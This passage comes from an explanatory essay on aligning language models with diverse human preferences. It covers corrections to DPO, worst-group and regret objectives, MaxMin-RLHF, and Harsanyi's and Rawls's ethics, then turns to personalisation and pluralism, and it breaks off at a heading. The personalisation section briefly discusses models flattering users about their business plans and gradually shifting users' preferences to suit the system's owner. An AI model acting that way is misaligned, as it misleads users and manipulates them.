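Here h is the difference between the policy's implied rewards for A and B, V is the variance of that difference across people, and σ″ measures how the logistic function curves. If V is 0, this is ordinary DPO.

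Suppose half the population has a reward difference of 2.6 in favour of A and the other half has a difference of 0.2 in favour of B, for an average of 1.2 in favour of A. People then choose A in 69% of comparisons. Ordinary DPO fits this with a difference of 0.80, which is below the true average. With the correct variance of 1.96, the new formula gives 1.29, which is much closer.

To estimate V, the developer needs pairs of comparisons made by the same person. The two comparisons in a pair can be about different prompts. The developer trains a model to predict the probability that one person makes both choices, then applies the model as though both comparisons were between the same two answers. This avoids asking people the same question twice, but it depends on the model generalising correctly from pairs of different questions to pairs of identical ones.

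The correction works best when people differ moderately. In the financial-aid example, the average reward difference is 1.2 and the variance is 19.4, so the formula gives a probability of −16%. Shirali and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number so that training can continue, but the formula is no longer a good approximation.

### Why an exact method discards disagreement

The approximation becomes unnecessary with much richer data. Suppose every user type is equally common and one person of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then find the policy with the best average reward, but only by training on the pairs where all types agree.

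For example, if one type's reward difference is 2 in favour of A and another's is 1 in favour of B, the average is 0.5 in favour of A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both types choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time, so when they agree, they choose A 73% of the time. This equals σ(1), where 1 is the number of types (2) multiplied by the average difference (0.5). The same relationship holds for any number of types, so a version of DPO that includes this multiplication recovers the average exactly.

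The drawback is that the method ignores 68% of the pairs in this example. With ten types, each evenly split, all ten would agree on only 0.2% of pairs.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains a policy directly and reliably finds the best one must ignore every pair on which types disagree. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry choices and a loss that depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give them. A developer can avoid this waste by fitting a reward model to each type and averaging their rewards, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

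### How many groups, and who belongs to them

These methods all assume some division of people into types. If there are too few types, a small group may never get its own model, because the algorithm improves its overall fit more by splitting a large group. If there are too many, each type has little data. In the film test, accuracy stayed between 75% and 76% with 5 to 25 clusters, then fell to 74% with 50. The gap between the best and worst cluster was smallest with 20 clusters, at 6.9 points, and reached 26.9 points with 50. Part of that increase may be chance, because small clusters give noisy results and the best and worst of 50 clusters tend to be further apart than the best and worst of 20.

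The number of types also multiplies when people differ in several unrelated ways. If users can prefer short or long answers and religious or secular ones, there are four types. Ten such differences would make 1,024. A developer who can model only four types has to merge people who agree on some things and disagree on others. Recorded groups have the same problem, since members of a demographic group often disagree with one another.

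There may be no natural boundary between types either. In the five-country survey, people's value scores clustered around the middle, so a line between "traditional" and "secular" users would separate many people with nearly identical views. With a continuous prior, the modeller doesn't have to draw such a line.

When a system assigns users to groups, its mistakes mostly affect minorities. Suppose a system asks each user in the 10% example for three comparisons, then gives them the policy for the type they more likely belong to. It assigns 96% of people correctly. But 39% of concise-type users pick the detailed answer at least once and so get the policy for detailed answers, while only 0.3% of the other users get the policy for concise answers by mistake.

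The system could instead use the probabilities. For a user with two concise picks out of three, the predicted chance of choosing the next concise answer would be 0.39 × 0.85 + 0.61 × 0.15 = 42%. The system could then mix the two styles or ask another question. A third concise pick would raise the chance that the user is the concise type from 39% to 78%.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong assignments by replacing some users' cluster labels with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 74.3% when they replaced half the labels, and to 72.0% when they replaced all of them. The gap between clusters grew from 11.3 to 18.7 points when they replaced three quarters of the labels. However, the labels affected only the running averages during training, and the model still saw each user's real profile. Giving somebody a policy trained for a different type of user could do much more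 harm.

Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group a system has put them in, change it, or opt out of personalisation. This is easy for a recorded attribute such as age. An inferred type has no name, so a developer would first have to work out what its members have in common and describe it in terms a user could recognise or reject.

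## Protecting the worst-served group and what it costs

Different groups often have to share one answer, because the developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to or has decided to treat everybody alike. Suppose group A makes up 80% of users and group B the other 20%, and a policy can give three answers:

| Answer | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward | Lower of the two rewards | Largest regret |
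|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |

A group's regret is the difference between the reward from its favourite answer and the reward it gets. Low regret means high fidelity to the group. With Answer 1, group A's regret is 0 and group B's is 4.

Answer 1 has the highest average reward. A worst-group objective, which prioritises improving the result for whichever group currently does worst, selects answer 2, as does a rule that minimises the largest regret. Moving from answer 1 to answer 2 lowers each A user's reward by 1 and raises each B user's by 3. Because there are four times as many A users as B users, the average falls by 0.2.

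A policy can also mix answers. If it gives answer 2 two thirds of the time and answer 3 the rest, both groups average 3.33, the highest score the worst-off group can get. Compared with always giving answer 2, A loses another 0.67 and B gains only 0.33. Under the regret rule, this mix is worse than answer 2 alone because it raises A's regret from 1 to 1.67.

Each of these policies is best for some weighting of the two groups. Answer 1 is best if A's weight is above 75%, and answer 2 is best if it is between 33% and 75%. The mixture is optimal only at 33%, so using the worst-group objective amounts to weighting B as two thirds of the population.

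*TPO* (2026), which extends worst-group training, describes the objective as protection against the least favourable mix of groups. If A's share of users later fell from 80% to 60%, the average reward would be 3.0 for answer 1 and 3.6 for answer 2. A developer who is unsure about future users might choose answer 2, accepting an average loss of 0.2 today to avoid a loss of 0.6 later.

### Adding 10 to one group's rewards

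Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so we can add 10 to all of B's rewards without changing any predicted choice. B's rewards for the three answers become 10, 13 and 14. A now has the lower reward whichever answer the policy gives, so the worst-group objective switches to answer 1, A's favourite. The average is still highest for answer 1, since every answer's average has risen by 2. The regret rule still selects answer 2, because B's best reward also rose by 10 and B's regret for each answer is unchanged. Two developers with identical data could therefore protect different groups simply because their reward models set B's zero point differently.

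Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem affects every way of combining an answer's rewards except a weighted average. Suppose a function f turns the groups' rewards for an answer into one score. If we add a constant to one group's rewards, the data stay the same, so the answers' order should too. They argue that this requires the gap between two scores to depend only on the gaps between the rewards:

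f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the lists of all groups' rewards for two answers, c is the list of added constants, and ψ is some function. Setting c to −r₁ shows that f and ψ differ only by a constant. It follows that ψ(a + b) = ψ(a) + ψ(b) for any two lists a and b. If f is continuous, or never falls when a reward rises, the only functions with this property are weighted sums. (Strictly, the cube of a weighted sum also preserves the order, but it ranks answers exactly as the sum does.)

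The proof rules out the worst-group objective on raw rewards. It also rules out another common proposal, multiplying the groups' rewards together, which favours answer 2 in the original example but answer 1 if we add 20 to B's rewards. The proof allows any weights, but Shirali and colleagues recommend counting each person equally because they think unequal weights need a strong justification.

However, the proof assumes that an answer's score depends only on the rewards for that answer. Shirali and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't cover the Borda count, which also depends on the rewards for the other answers. It doesn't cover regret either, for the same reason. B's regret from answer 1 is 4 both before the change (4 − 0) and after it (14 − 10). A training loss also avoids the problem, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. A developer can therefore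 still protect the worst-served group, but has to identify it using a measure other than raw reward.

Regret has its own weakness because it depends on which answers are available. Suppose the policy could also give answer 4, with a reward of −20 for A and 7 for B. Nobody would seriously propose giving it, but it raises B's best possible reward to 7. B's regret from answer 2 then rises from 1 to 4, while answer 3 has a regret of 3 for both groups, so the regret rule switches from answer 2 to answer 3. A developer could exclude answers like this, but would need a reason that both groups could accept.

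Another option is to use the same zero point for every group, such as the answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote. The worst-group objective would then compare each group's improvement over those answers, and the undetectable constant cannot affect that improvement. The result would depend on how good the reference answers already were for each group.

None of these solutions determines how large B's rewards should be relative to A's. If B's rewards were twice as large (0, 6 and 8), answer 2 would have the highest average, at 4.4 against 4.0 for answer 1. If they were more than three times as large, answer 3 would have a smaller largest regret than answer 2. The fitted scale reflects how consistently people answer, so B's members will get too little weight if they care as much as A's but answer more carelessly.

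### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh and colleagues applied the worst-group objective to losses in 2024, in group-robust preference optimisation. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, so a group that supplies 80% of the comparisons has the most influence. Their method instead aims for:

minimise, over policies π, the largest of L₁(π), L₂(π), …, L_K(π)

L₁(π) is the average DPO loss on the first group's comparisons, and so on for all K groups. Since the largest loss can suddenly switch from one group to another, the method doesn't train only on the worst group. It gives each group a weight and repeats these steps:

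1. Draw a random comparison and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by e raised to the loss times a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the policy on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight.

The algorithm also corrects for group size. A group with a fifth of the data is sampled a fifth of the time, so the algorithm multiplies each of its losses by five.

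Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.4 and 0.8, and the step size is 0.5. Updating both weights once changes them to 45% and 55%, and ten updates at the same losses would change them to 12% and 88%. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as it gets more weight, which slows the shift. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if training changes only the model's last layer, the average of the policies produced during training approaches the lowest achievable worst-group loss. Halving the bound on the remaining error takes four times as many steps.

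They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and hurt average performance, and propose a setting χ between 0 and 1:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss

When χ is 0, the formula counts the worst group only as part of the average, and when χ is 1, it is the full worst-group objective. If we apply it to the rewards in the three-answer example, with the original zero points, answer 1 is best until χ reaches about 0.06, and answer 2 is best from there to about 0.58. Above that, the policy should mix answers 2 and 3. A small χ is enough to switch to answer 2 because the averages of answers 1 and 2 are so close. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future research.

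### A policy that knows the user's group

In this method, the prompt includes the user's group, so the policy can answer each group differently. In the three-answer example, it could give answer 1 to A and answer 3 to B, and neither group would have any regret. Ramesh and colleagues prove that ordinary and worst-group training then have the same best policy, provided the model is flexible enough to represent it.

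The method can still help, because a real model has limited data and capacity and may fit some groups better than others. If the model predicts B's preferences badly, further training may help B with little or no harm to A. But when A and B want different answers and must share one, any move away from A's favourite leaves A worse off.

The experiments mostly concern unequal fit. Ramesh and colleagues simulated two groups with 300 comparisons, varying the groups' sizes and how hard their preferences were to learn. When only the sizes differed, weighting each comparison based on its group's size worked nearly as well as the robust method. The robust method had a larger advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

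They also tested a version based on identity preference optimisation, a method related to DPO that trains the preferred answer's advantage over the rejected one towards a fixed size instead of increasing it indefinitely. In some simulations, this version lowered the worst group's loss but chose worse answers for the worst-served group than the ordinary method did. A lower worst-group loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better result for any group.

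The main test with real people's opinions used Google's Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt was a question about the opinion of people in a named country, followed by the possible responses. The most popular response in that country counted as the winner, and another response picked at random as the loser. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap in loss between the best- and worst-served countries.

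Training gave more weight to groups 2 and 5. If Ramesh and colleagues numbered the countries in the order they listed them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five countries, with 712 questions, so a lack of data can't explain its poor results. The model was already worse at predicting these two groups' opinions before preference training.

The test shows that reweighting can even out how well a model predicts opinion in different countries. But the model never had to choose one response for all five countries, so the test gives little evidence about who would lose from a compromise. The test also ignored disagreement within each country, since it counted a response as the winner whether 51% or 95% of people chose it. Ramesh and colleagues add that the method has no significant advantage when groups have equal data and are equally hard to learn.

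### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tackled the shared-answer problem more directly, with a policy that isn't told the user's group. They first proved a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best policy for a particular group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. With two groups, the bound is four times as high for a 20% minority as for an 80% majority.

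The method sorts annotators into clusters, fits a reward model to each, and trains one policy. At every step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and trains on that group's reward model. In the three-answer example, a policy that starts with answer 1 would train on B's rewards until B's average reward matched A's, then alternate between the two and end near the mixture that gives both groups 3.33. If B's reward model scored everything 10 points higher, the policy would train only on A's rewards. The method therefore needs a common zero point for the groups' reward models, which the annotators' comparisons don't determine.

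The first experiment trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated majority that liked positive text and a simulated minority that liked short text. With an 80–20 split, training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. This was a favourable case because a review can be both positive and short, and each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

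The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of user groups simulated by GPT-4. For one pair, a single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from each group predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by 10 to 1, the figures were 72% and 42%. Compared with the 10-to-1 mix, equal representation therefore lowered accuracy for the majority by about 5 percentage points and raised it for the minority by 28.

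GPT-4 then judged the trained policies' answers against the original model's on 50 prompts. The table shows the results averaged over the three pairs of groups.

| Training | Win rate for the first group | Win rate for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
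| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF does about 12 points better than the 10-to-1 version for the second group and apparently no worse for the first. But its reward models appear to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so the second row is a fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the gain for the second group is only about 4 points. Each figure is based on at most 150 judgments, so it could be off by about 8 points either way. Most of the measured benefit may come from balancing the data, which a developer could do without a worst-group objective if annotators' groups were known.

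### Later methods and the cost to the majority

Chidambaram and colleagues replace raw rewards with regret. As described earlier, their method trains one policy for each inferred user type. It then combines these into a single policy that keeps the largest regret small. Simply choosing at random between A's best policy (answer 1) and B's best policy (answer 3) cannot bring the largest regret below 1.71. Answer 2 has a regret of 1 for both groups, but neither group's best policy would ever give it.

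*Projection Optimization* (2025) places worst-group training at one end of a family of rules, so a developer can choose a less extreme one. It also allows groups to disagree about which rule to use. The developer can train the policy to come as close as possible to satisfying every group's target, or to minimise a weighted sum of squared distances from the separate targets.

A developer could also maximise the average while guaranteeing each group a minimum. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies this for a developer with a limited budget for collecting comparisons. For groups that don't overlap, its proof uses a method that first selects the most valuable comparisons needed to meet each group's minimum, then uses the rest of the budget on the most valuable comparisons that remain. In the three-answer example, if B must get at least 2, the best policy gives answer 2 two thirds of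 the time and answer 1 otherwise. A gets 4.33 and the average is 3.87. A loses 0.67, compared with 1 if the policy always gave answer 2. Like the worst-group objective, a guaranteed minimum requires a zero point. The developer can avoid needing one by limiting B's regret to 2 instead.

The loss to each group also depends on the reward it could have got. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* separates two reasons why a group's members might get less than their favourite answers would give them, even if a policy served only that group. Suppose half of B gives answers 2 and 3 rewards of 6 and 0, while the other half gives them 0 and 8. B's averages are still 3 and 4. Its members would get 7 on average if each had their own favourite, but any single answer gives the group at most 4, so disagreement within B lowers their average reward by 3. If the penalty for drift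 also limited answer 3 to 40% of responses, the most B could get would be 3.4, a further loss of 0.6. Neither loss comes from sharing a policy with A, so giving B more weight wouldn't remove either.

Two recent results suggest that helping smaller groups need not hurt the average. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preferences vary in the DPO formula, without a worst-group objective. On PRISM, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way separated preferred from rejected answers more clearly than one trained with ordinary DPO, in every demographic category tested and with no loss overall. This measures how the model scores existing answers, and the paper cautions that it doesn't capture the quality of new ones.

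*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports the other result, which comes from general machine learning. In its test, ordinary training averaged 55% accuracy, but only 8% for the worst group. Worst-group training raised these figures to 70% and 56%, and the paper's own method to 71% and 61%. Average and worst-group accuracy could both rise because ordinary training had failed badly on some groups and the task had correct labels. When two groups want different answers to the same prompt, changing a policy that already maximizes average reward can't raise that average. None of these experiments measures how much a majority of real users loses when a shared answer changes to suit a minority.

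Other methods called robust protect against changes in preferences or doubtful labels. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address the risk that future users' preferences will differ from those in the training data, for example because they live in another region. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concentrates on doubtful labels. If 60% of annotators chose an answer, training might allow for a true share between 55% and 65% and use whichever value in that range is worst for the current policy. This makes training more cautious about uncertain preferences, but it doesn't single out any group for protection.

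### When the worst-off group is only the noisiest

Worst-group training on losses avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero but introduces another. Some groups have a high loss however well the model serves them. If 40% of a group's labels on every pair go against the group's usual choice, the best possible prediction is 60%, and the average loss can't fall below:

−0.6 × log(0.6) − 0.4 × log(0.4) = 0.67

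Coin-flipping has a loss of 0.69, so there is almost nothing to gain. For a group with only 15% of its labels in conflict, the lowest possible loss is 0.42.

Suppose the first group's current loss is 0.68 and can fall by less than 0.01, while the second's is 0.60 and could fall by 0.18. The worst-group objective still gives more weight to the first group because its current loss is higher. With a step size of 0.5 and constant losses, the first group would have 98% of the weight after 100 updates.

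The second group's loss could rise to 0.67 without affecting the objective. At that level, the model would assign a probability of only about 51.5% to the answer that 85% of the group prefers. Training would focus on loss caused by one group's inconsistent preferences and neglect the other group.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) prove in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* that worst-case training can make this mistake. In their example, a model must use a single value, either 0.3 or 0.6, to estimate the average of each of two sets of numbers. Every number in the first set is 0.1, and the second set is half 0s and half 1s. The error is the squared distance between the estimate and each number.

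| Estimate | Error on first set | Error on second set | Largest error | Largest error above that set's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case training picks 0.6 because it slightly reduces the error on the noisy set, although it makes the error on the other set six times as large. Agarwal and Zhang subtract from the error on each set the lowest error that any available model achieves on it, which leaves the regret. Applying the worst-case rule to regret instead of error picks 0.3. In the example with two groups of annotators, the regret is 0.01 for the noisy group and 0.18 for the neglected one, so training focuses on the neglected group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) and *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) develop algorithms for objectives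 of this kind.

Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case in which the subtraction does harm. One model has an error of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second. Another has an error of just over 0.5 on the first group and 0.4 on the second, which makes it better for almost any purpose. A third model has no error on the first group but an error of 1 on the second. The first group's regret is measured against this third model, so it is 0.5 under the first model and slightly more under the second, and the regret rule chooses the first model. As with answer 4, an option that nobody would use has changed the result.

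A developer also has to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss. One way is to train a separate model for each group and measure its loss on held-out comparisons. A small group may have too little data to train a good model, in which case the estimate will be too high. Subtracting that estimate from the group's actual loss would make the group look better served than it is, so the groups with the least data could lose the protection they were supposed to get.

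We can't tell from even a perfect estimate why a group's labels conflict. As in the earlier 60–40 split, its members may be wavering or firmly divided. If they waver, subtracting 0.67 is reasonable because no policy could predict their choices better. If they are firmly divided, subtracting 0.67 hides the 40%, whose choices a model could predict almost perfectly if it treated them as a separate group.

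## Whether one policy should serve everyone

A developer can train a model for the highest average reward, for the worst-served group, or for each person separately. Choosing between these goals is an ethical question, and comparisons of answers can't settle it. The main positions give different results in three cases:

- Some users like short answers and others like long ones.
- A user asks whether it would be wrong to move a father with dementia into a care home against his wishes.
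- The moderator of an online forum asks whether a joke about a small religious minority is insulting. Most members of the minority think so, and most other people don't.

### Adding up gains and losses

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for judging a policy by the sum of people's gains and losses. He assumed that each person values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, where utility measures how much the person wants an outcome. He also assumed that a fair overall ranking of policies treats gambles in the same way, and that it matches people's views whenever they all agree about two policies. Harsanyi proved from these premises that the overall ranking must order policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the weights are equal, the policy with the highest average utility ranks first.

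Suppose half of users want answer A, half want answer B, and everyone gains equally from getting the answer they want. Harsanyi's rule treats always giving A as equally good as giving each answer half the time, because the average utility is the same. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that giving both sides a chance is fairer. A common reply is that if people mind being left out, their utilities should already include that. But an annotator who compares two single answers has no way to express that they mind being left out.

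Unanimous preferences can also be mistaken. Everyone who asks about their own business plan might prefer to hear that it is sound. Harsanyi later excluded preferences based on factual errors or on hostile motives such as malice. Comparison data includes both kinds, because annotators record their choices but not their reasons.

The proof also does not determine the weights. Equal weights make sense only if there is a common scale for different people's gains, and the economist Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish one. Harsanyi answered that people compare gains all the time by imagining themselves in another person's situation, with that person's tastes. For example, a passenger who gives up a seat to somebody on crutches has made such a comparison.

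Comparison data doesn't supply this scale. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a medium-length answer and a gamble with a 25% chance of a long answer and a 75% chance of a short one, then medium is a quarter of the way from short to long in utility. Bradley-Terry rewards depend on how consistently a person chooses one answer over another. Neither can be used to compare how much a long answer matters to this person with how much a short one matters to somebody else.

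A developer could score each person's least preferred answer 0 and their most preferred answer 1, but this would treat a mild taste for brevity the same as a dyslexic reader's need for it. Such errors may do little damage for answer length, but they matter more for the joke. As in the financial-aid example, the best choice on average depends on how much a minority has at stake, which comparisons can't measure.

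In the care-home question, Harsanyi's sum includes the father's utility, but a reward model trained on users' preferences leaves it out unless the annotators happen to think of him.

### Putting the worst-off first

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents, religion or social position. Harsanyi had used a similar test, but he assumed that people would give themselves an equal chance of being anyone and so would choose the principles with the highest average utility. Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning those odds. He also thought they would care little about gains above a decent minimum, and that some alternatives could leave them with a life they couldn't accept. He concluded that they would secure equal liberties and fair opportunities first, and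 then allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

Harsanyi objected that always guarding against the worst outcome is irrational. Someone who did this would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash. Rawls agreed that it would be a poor rule for everyday decisions. He meant it for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy, where the stakes are high and people can't easily leave.

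The rule can also require large losses for tiny gains. Suppose a change raises the well-being of the 1,000 worst-off users by 0.01 each and lowers that of 999,000 others by 1 each, leaving those others still better off than the 1,000. Strict priority for the worst-off requires the change. Rawls replied that such trade-offs are unlikely between real institutions, because arrangements that help the worst-off usually help others too. That reply is weaker for a language model, since a change to its answers can easily help one group and harm another.

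A milder view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, gives extra but limited weight to people who are badly off. For example, a developer could add up the square roots of people's well-being. Raising someone from 1 to 2 would count about two and a half times as much as raising someone from 9 to 10. In most realistic cases, this rule would reject the change that takes 1 unit from each of 999,000 people, but it requires both a common scale and a zero point.

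Rawls also defined the worst off differently, by their rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. A worst-group objective protects whichever group the model serves worst, which could be a wealthy group with unusual tastes.

Rawls's reasoning gives little support for a worst-group rule on answer length, because an overlong answer doesn't leave anyone with an unacceptable life. In the care-home case, it would be a reason to focus on the father, who may be the most vulnerable person involved. For the joke, self-respect is a reason to take the minority's judgment seriously. But Rawls gave basic liberties, including free speech, priority over the rule about the worst-off, so his theory doesn't automatically favour the people who take offence.

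### Giving each person their own answer

Averaging and priority for the worst-off both help a developer choose a shared policy. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that people often don't need to share one:

1. People legitimately differ in what helps them. One reader wants formal notation and another wants an analogy.
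2. No method of combining their preferences is neutral between values.
3. A pooled model aims at an average user who doesn't exist, and it serves minorities worst.
4. A model that adapts to each person can help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off.
5. Fixed limits can keep the risks manageable.

The claim about neutrality draws on Arrow's 1950 theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't transfer directly to reward models. The theorem also assumes that only rankings are available, so it doesn't rule out adding up utilities measured on a common scale. Personalisation isn't neutral either, because it gives the person asking more influence than the other people the answer affects.

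The claim about the average user is partly right. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, so a model trained on their pooled preferences favours directness, which suits most people. But if people also split 60–40 on two other, unrelated qualities, only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three, and the other 78% would dislike something about the model.

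As evidence that personalisation helps, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting a user's product ratings or writing headlines in an author's style. These gains show that a person's history improves predictions about them, but not that personalisation leaves them better off. Personalisation also has drawbacks for users whom the pooled model already suits. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences.

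Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea replies that instability is a reason to use more sophisticated modelling, since some preferences, such as a liking for a certain style, are fairly stable. Identifying the stable preferences would still require repeated judgments from each person.

#### Third parties, flattery and disputed facts

Gârbacea would personalise behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, length and technical level. Standards for factual accuracy, safety and harm to others would stay the same for everyone. Responses on value-laden topics could be personalised to some extent, with safeguards such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them.

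These categories settle the question of length. They work less well for the care home, a value-laden topic that could also involve harm to a third party. For the joke, a system might learn that the moderator usually finds such jokes harmless and answer accordingly. That would satisfy the moderator, but members of the minority would bear the consequences.

Flattery is a problem even when it affects only the user. If a user always picks replies that praise their business plan, their choices don't show whether they like a warm tone, which the system may personalise, or want to hear that the plan is good, which might be false. Gârbacea also warns that a system could gradually shift people's preferences to suit its owner, or satisfy their current views so well that they never reconsider them. She proposes that systems satisfy preferences only while meeting a requirement to show people diverse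 viewpoints, and points out that many users don't want to live in a filter bubble. Somebody still has to decide how strong that requirement should be for users who don't want it.

She also argues that pooled models manipulate people by pushing everyone towards the same norms. She cites Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), who found that extensive use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. This suggests that existing models can narrow the range of opinions people express, but it doesn't show whether pooling preferences caused this, or make personalised flattery less harmful.

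Keeping facts the same for everyone is harder when a question has several defensible answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A personalised model might give 1957 to a user in Kuala Lumpur and 1963 to one in Sabah. Each would get a familiar date without learning why other Malaysians give a different one. A single answer with both dates would serve both users better.

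Personalisation therefore still needs a shared policy for its limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) catalogues the benefits and risks of personalisation and proposes three tiers of restrictions and requirements. Users could adapt a model within limits set by governments and the organisation that provides it. People will disagree about those limits too. Gârbacea suggests setting them through public deliberation and giving people ways to contest the result.

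### Putting the disagreement into the answer

A shared policy doesn't have to pick a side. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the range of views that a society finds acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks it to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last of these as:

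P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and g is the reference population. P_M is the probability that the model answers y, and P_H is the share of people in g who give that answer. Researchers have to estimate P_H from a sample.

| Form of pluralism | Answer length | Care home | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | A short summary, then details | The main considerations on each side | Why people take the joke differently |
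| Steerable | Short if the user asks for that | The view of a named religion or philosophy | The view of a group the moderator names |
| Distributional | Short as often as people prefer it | "Yes" as often as people say yes | "Insulting" as often as people say so |

Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it would make the advice given to the man's family depend on chance. The result also depends on the choice of population. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about special privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. A model that matched these national figures would misrepresent both Malay respondents, 73% of whom supported keeping the privileges, and respondents from East Malaysia, 65% of whom preferred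 equal treatment.

Steering gives users more control than a system that guesses their views, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a model may change its answer on request without representing the perspective faithfully. Members of a group may also disagree. Ali and colleagues found that women agreed only moderately with one another about toxicity, so a request for "women's view" of a remark has no single correct answer. A moderator could keep naming perspectives until the model gave the desired verdict.

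An Overton answer would probably help the family most, because it gives them considerations they may have missed. But it is difficult to decide which answers are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones, which Sorensen and colleagues call false balance. If the range follows public opinion, it will include contempt for a minority wherever it is common. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* instead describes the target as views that people have checked for relevance or defensibility, which leaves open who should check them.

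An answer that gives several perspectives doesn't require a separate model for each community. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined the output of several community-specific models and used another model to summarise it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one small model to give such answers by itself.

#### Diversity as an end in itself

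Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve disagreement among annotators as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). In their account, researchers treated disagreement as error when early language technology dealt with tasks such as labelling parts of speech. Later, in work on subjects like hate speech, researchers used it to improve their systems. Now that chatbots influence people's decisions and political beliefs, Xu, Santosh and Plank want developers to preserve disagreement as a design principle, because it reflects the variety of human values.

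Most of the benefits that Xu, Santosh and Plank list are practical, such as more representative models and greater transparency. These are good reasons to keep individual annotations, but they don't show that diversity is valuable in itself. That stronger claim also needs an exception for mistakes, since nobody benefits from preserving an annotation based on a misread instruction. Xu and colleagues make this exception, and acknowledge that it is difficult in practice to tell errors from genuine differences.

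For cases that require one decision, they usefully suggest doing what a divided court does, which is to issue a single ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. A model advising the moderator could recommend removing the joke, then explain why some people, including some members of the minority, would leave it up. The decision would still favour one side, but the forum could consider the losing side's reasons if it reviewed its rules.

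### Answers that several sides accept

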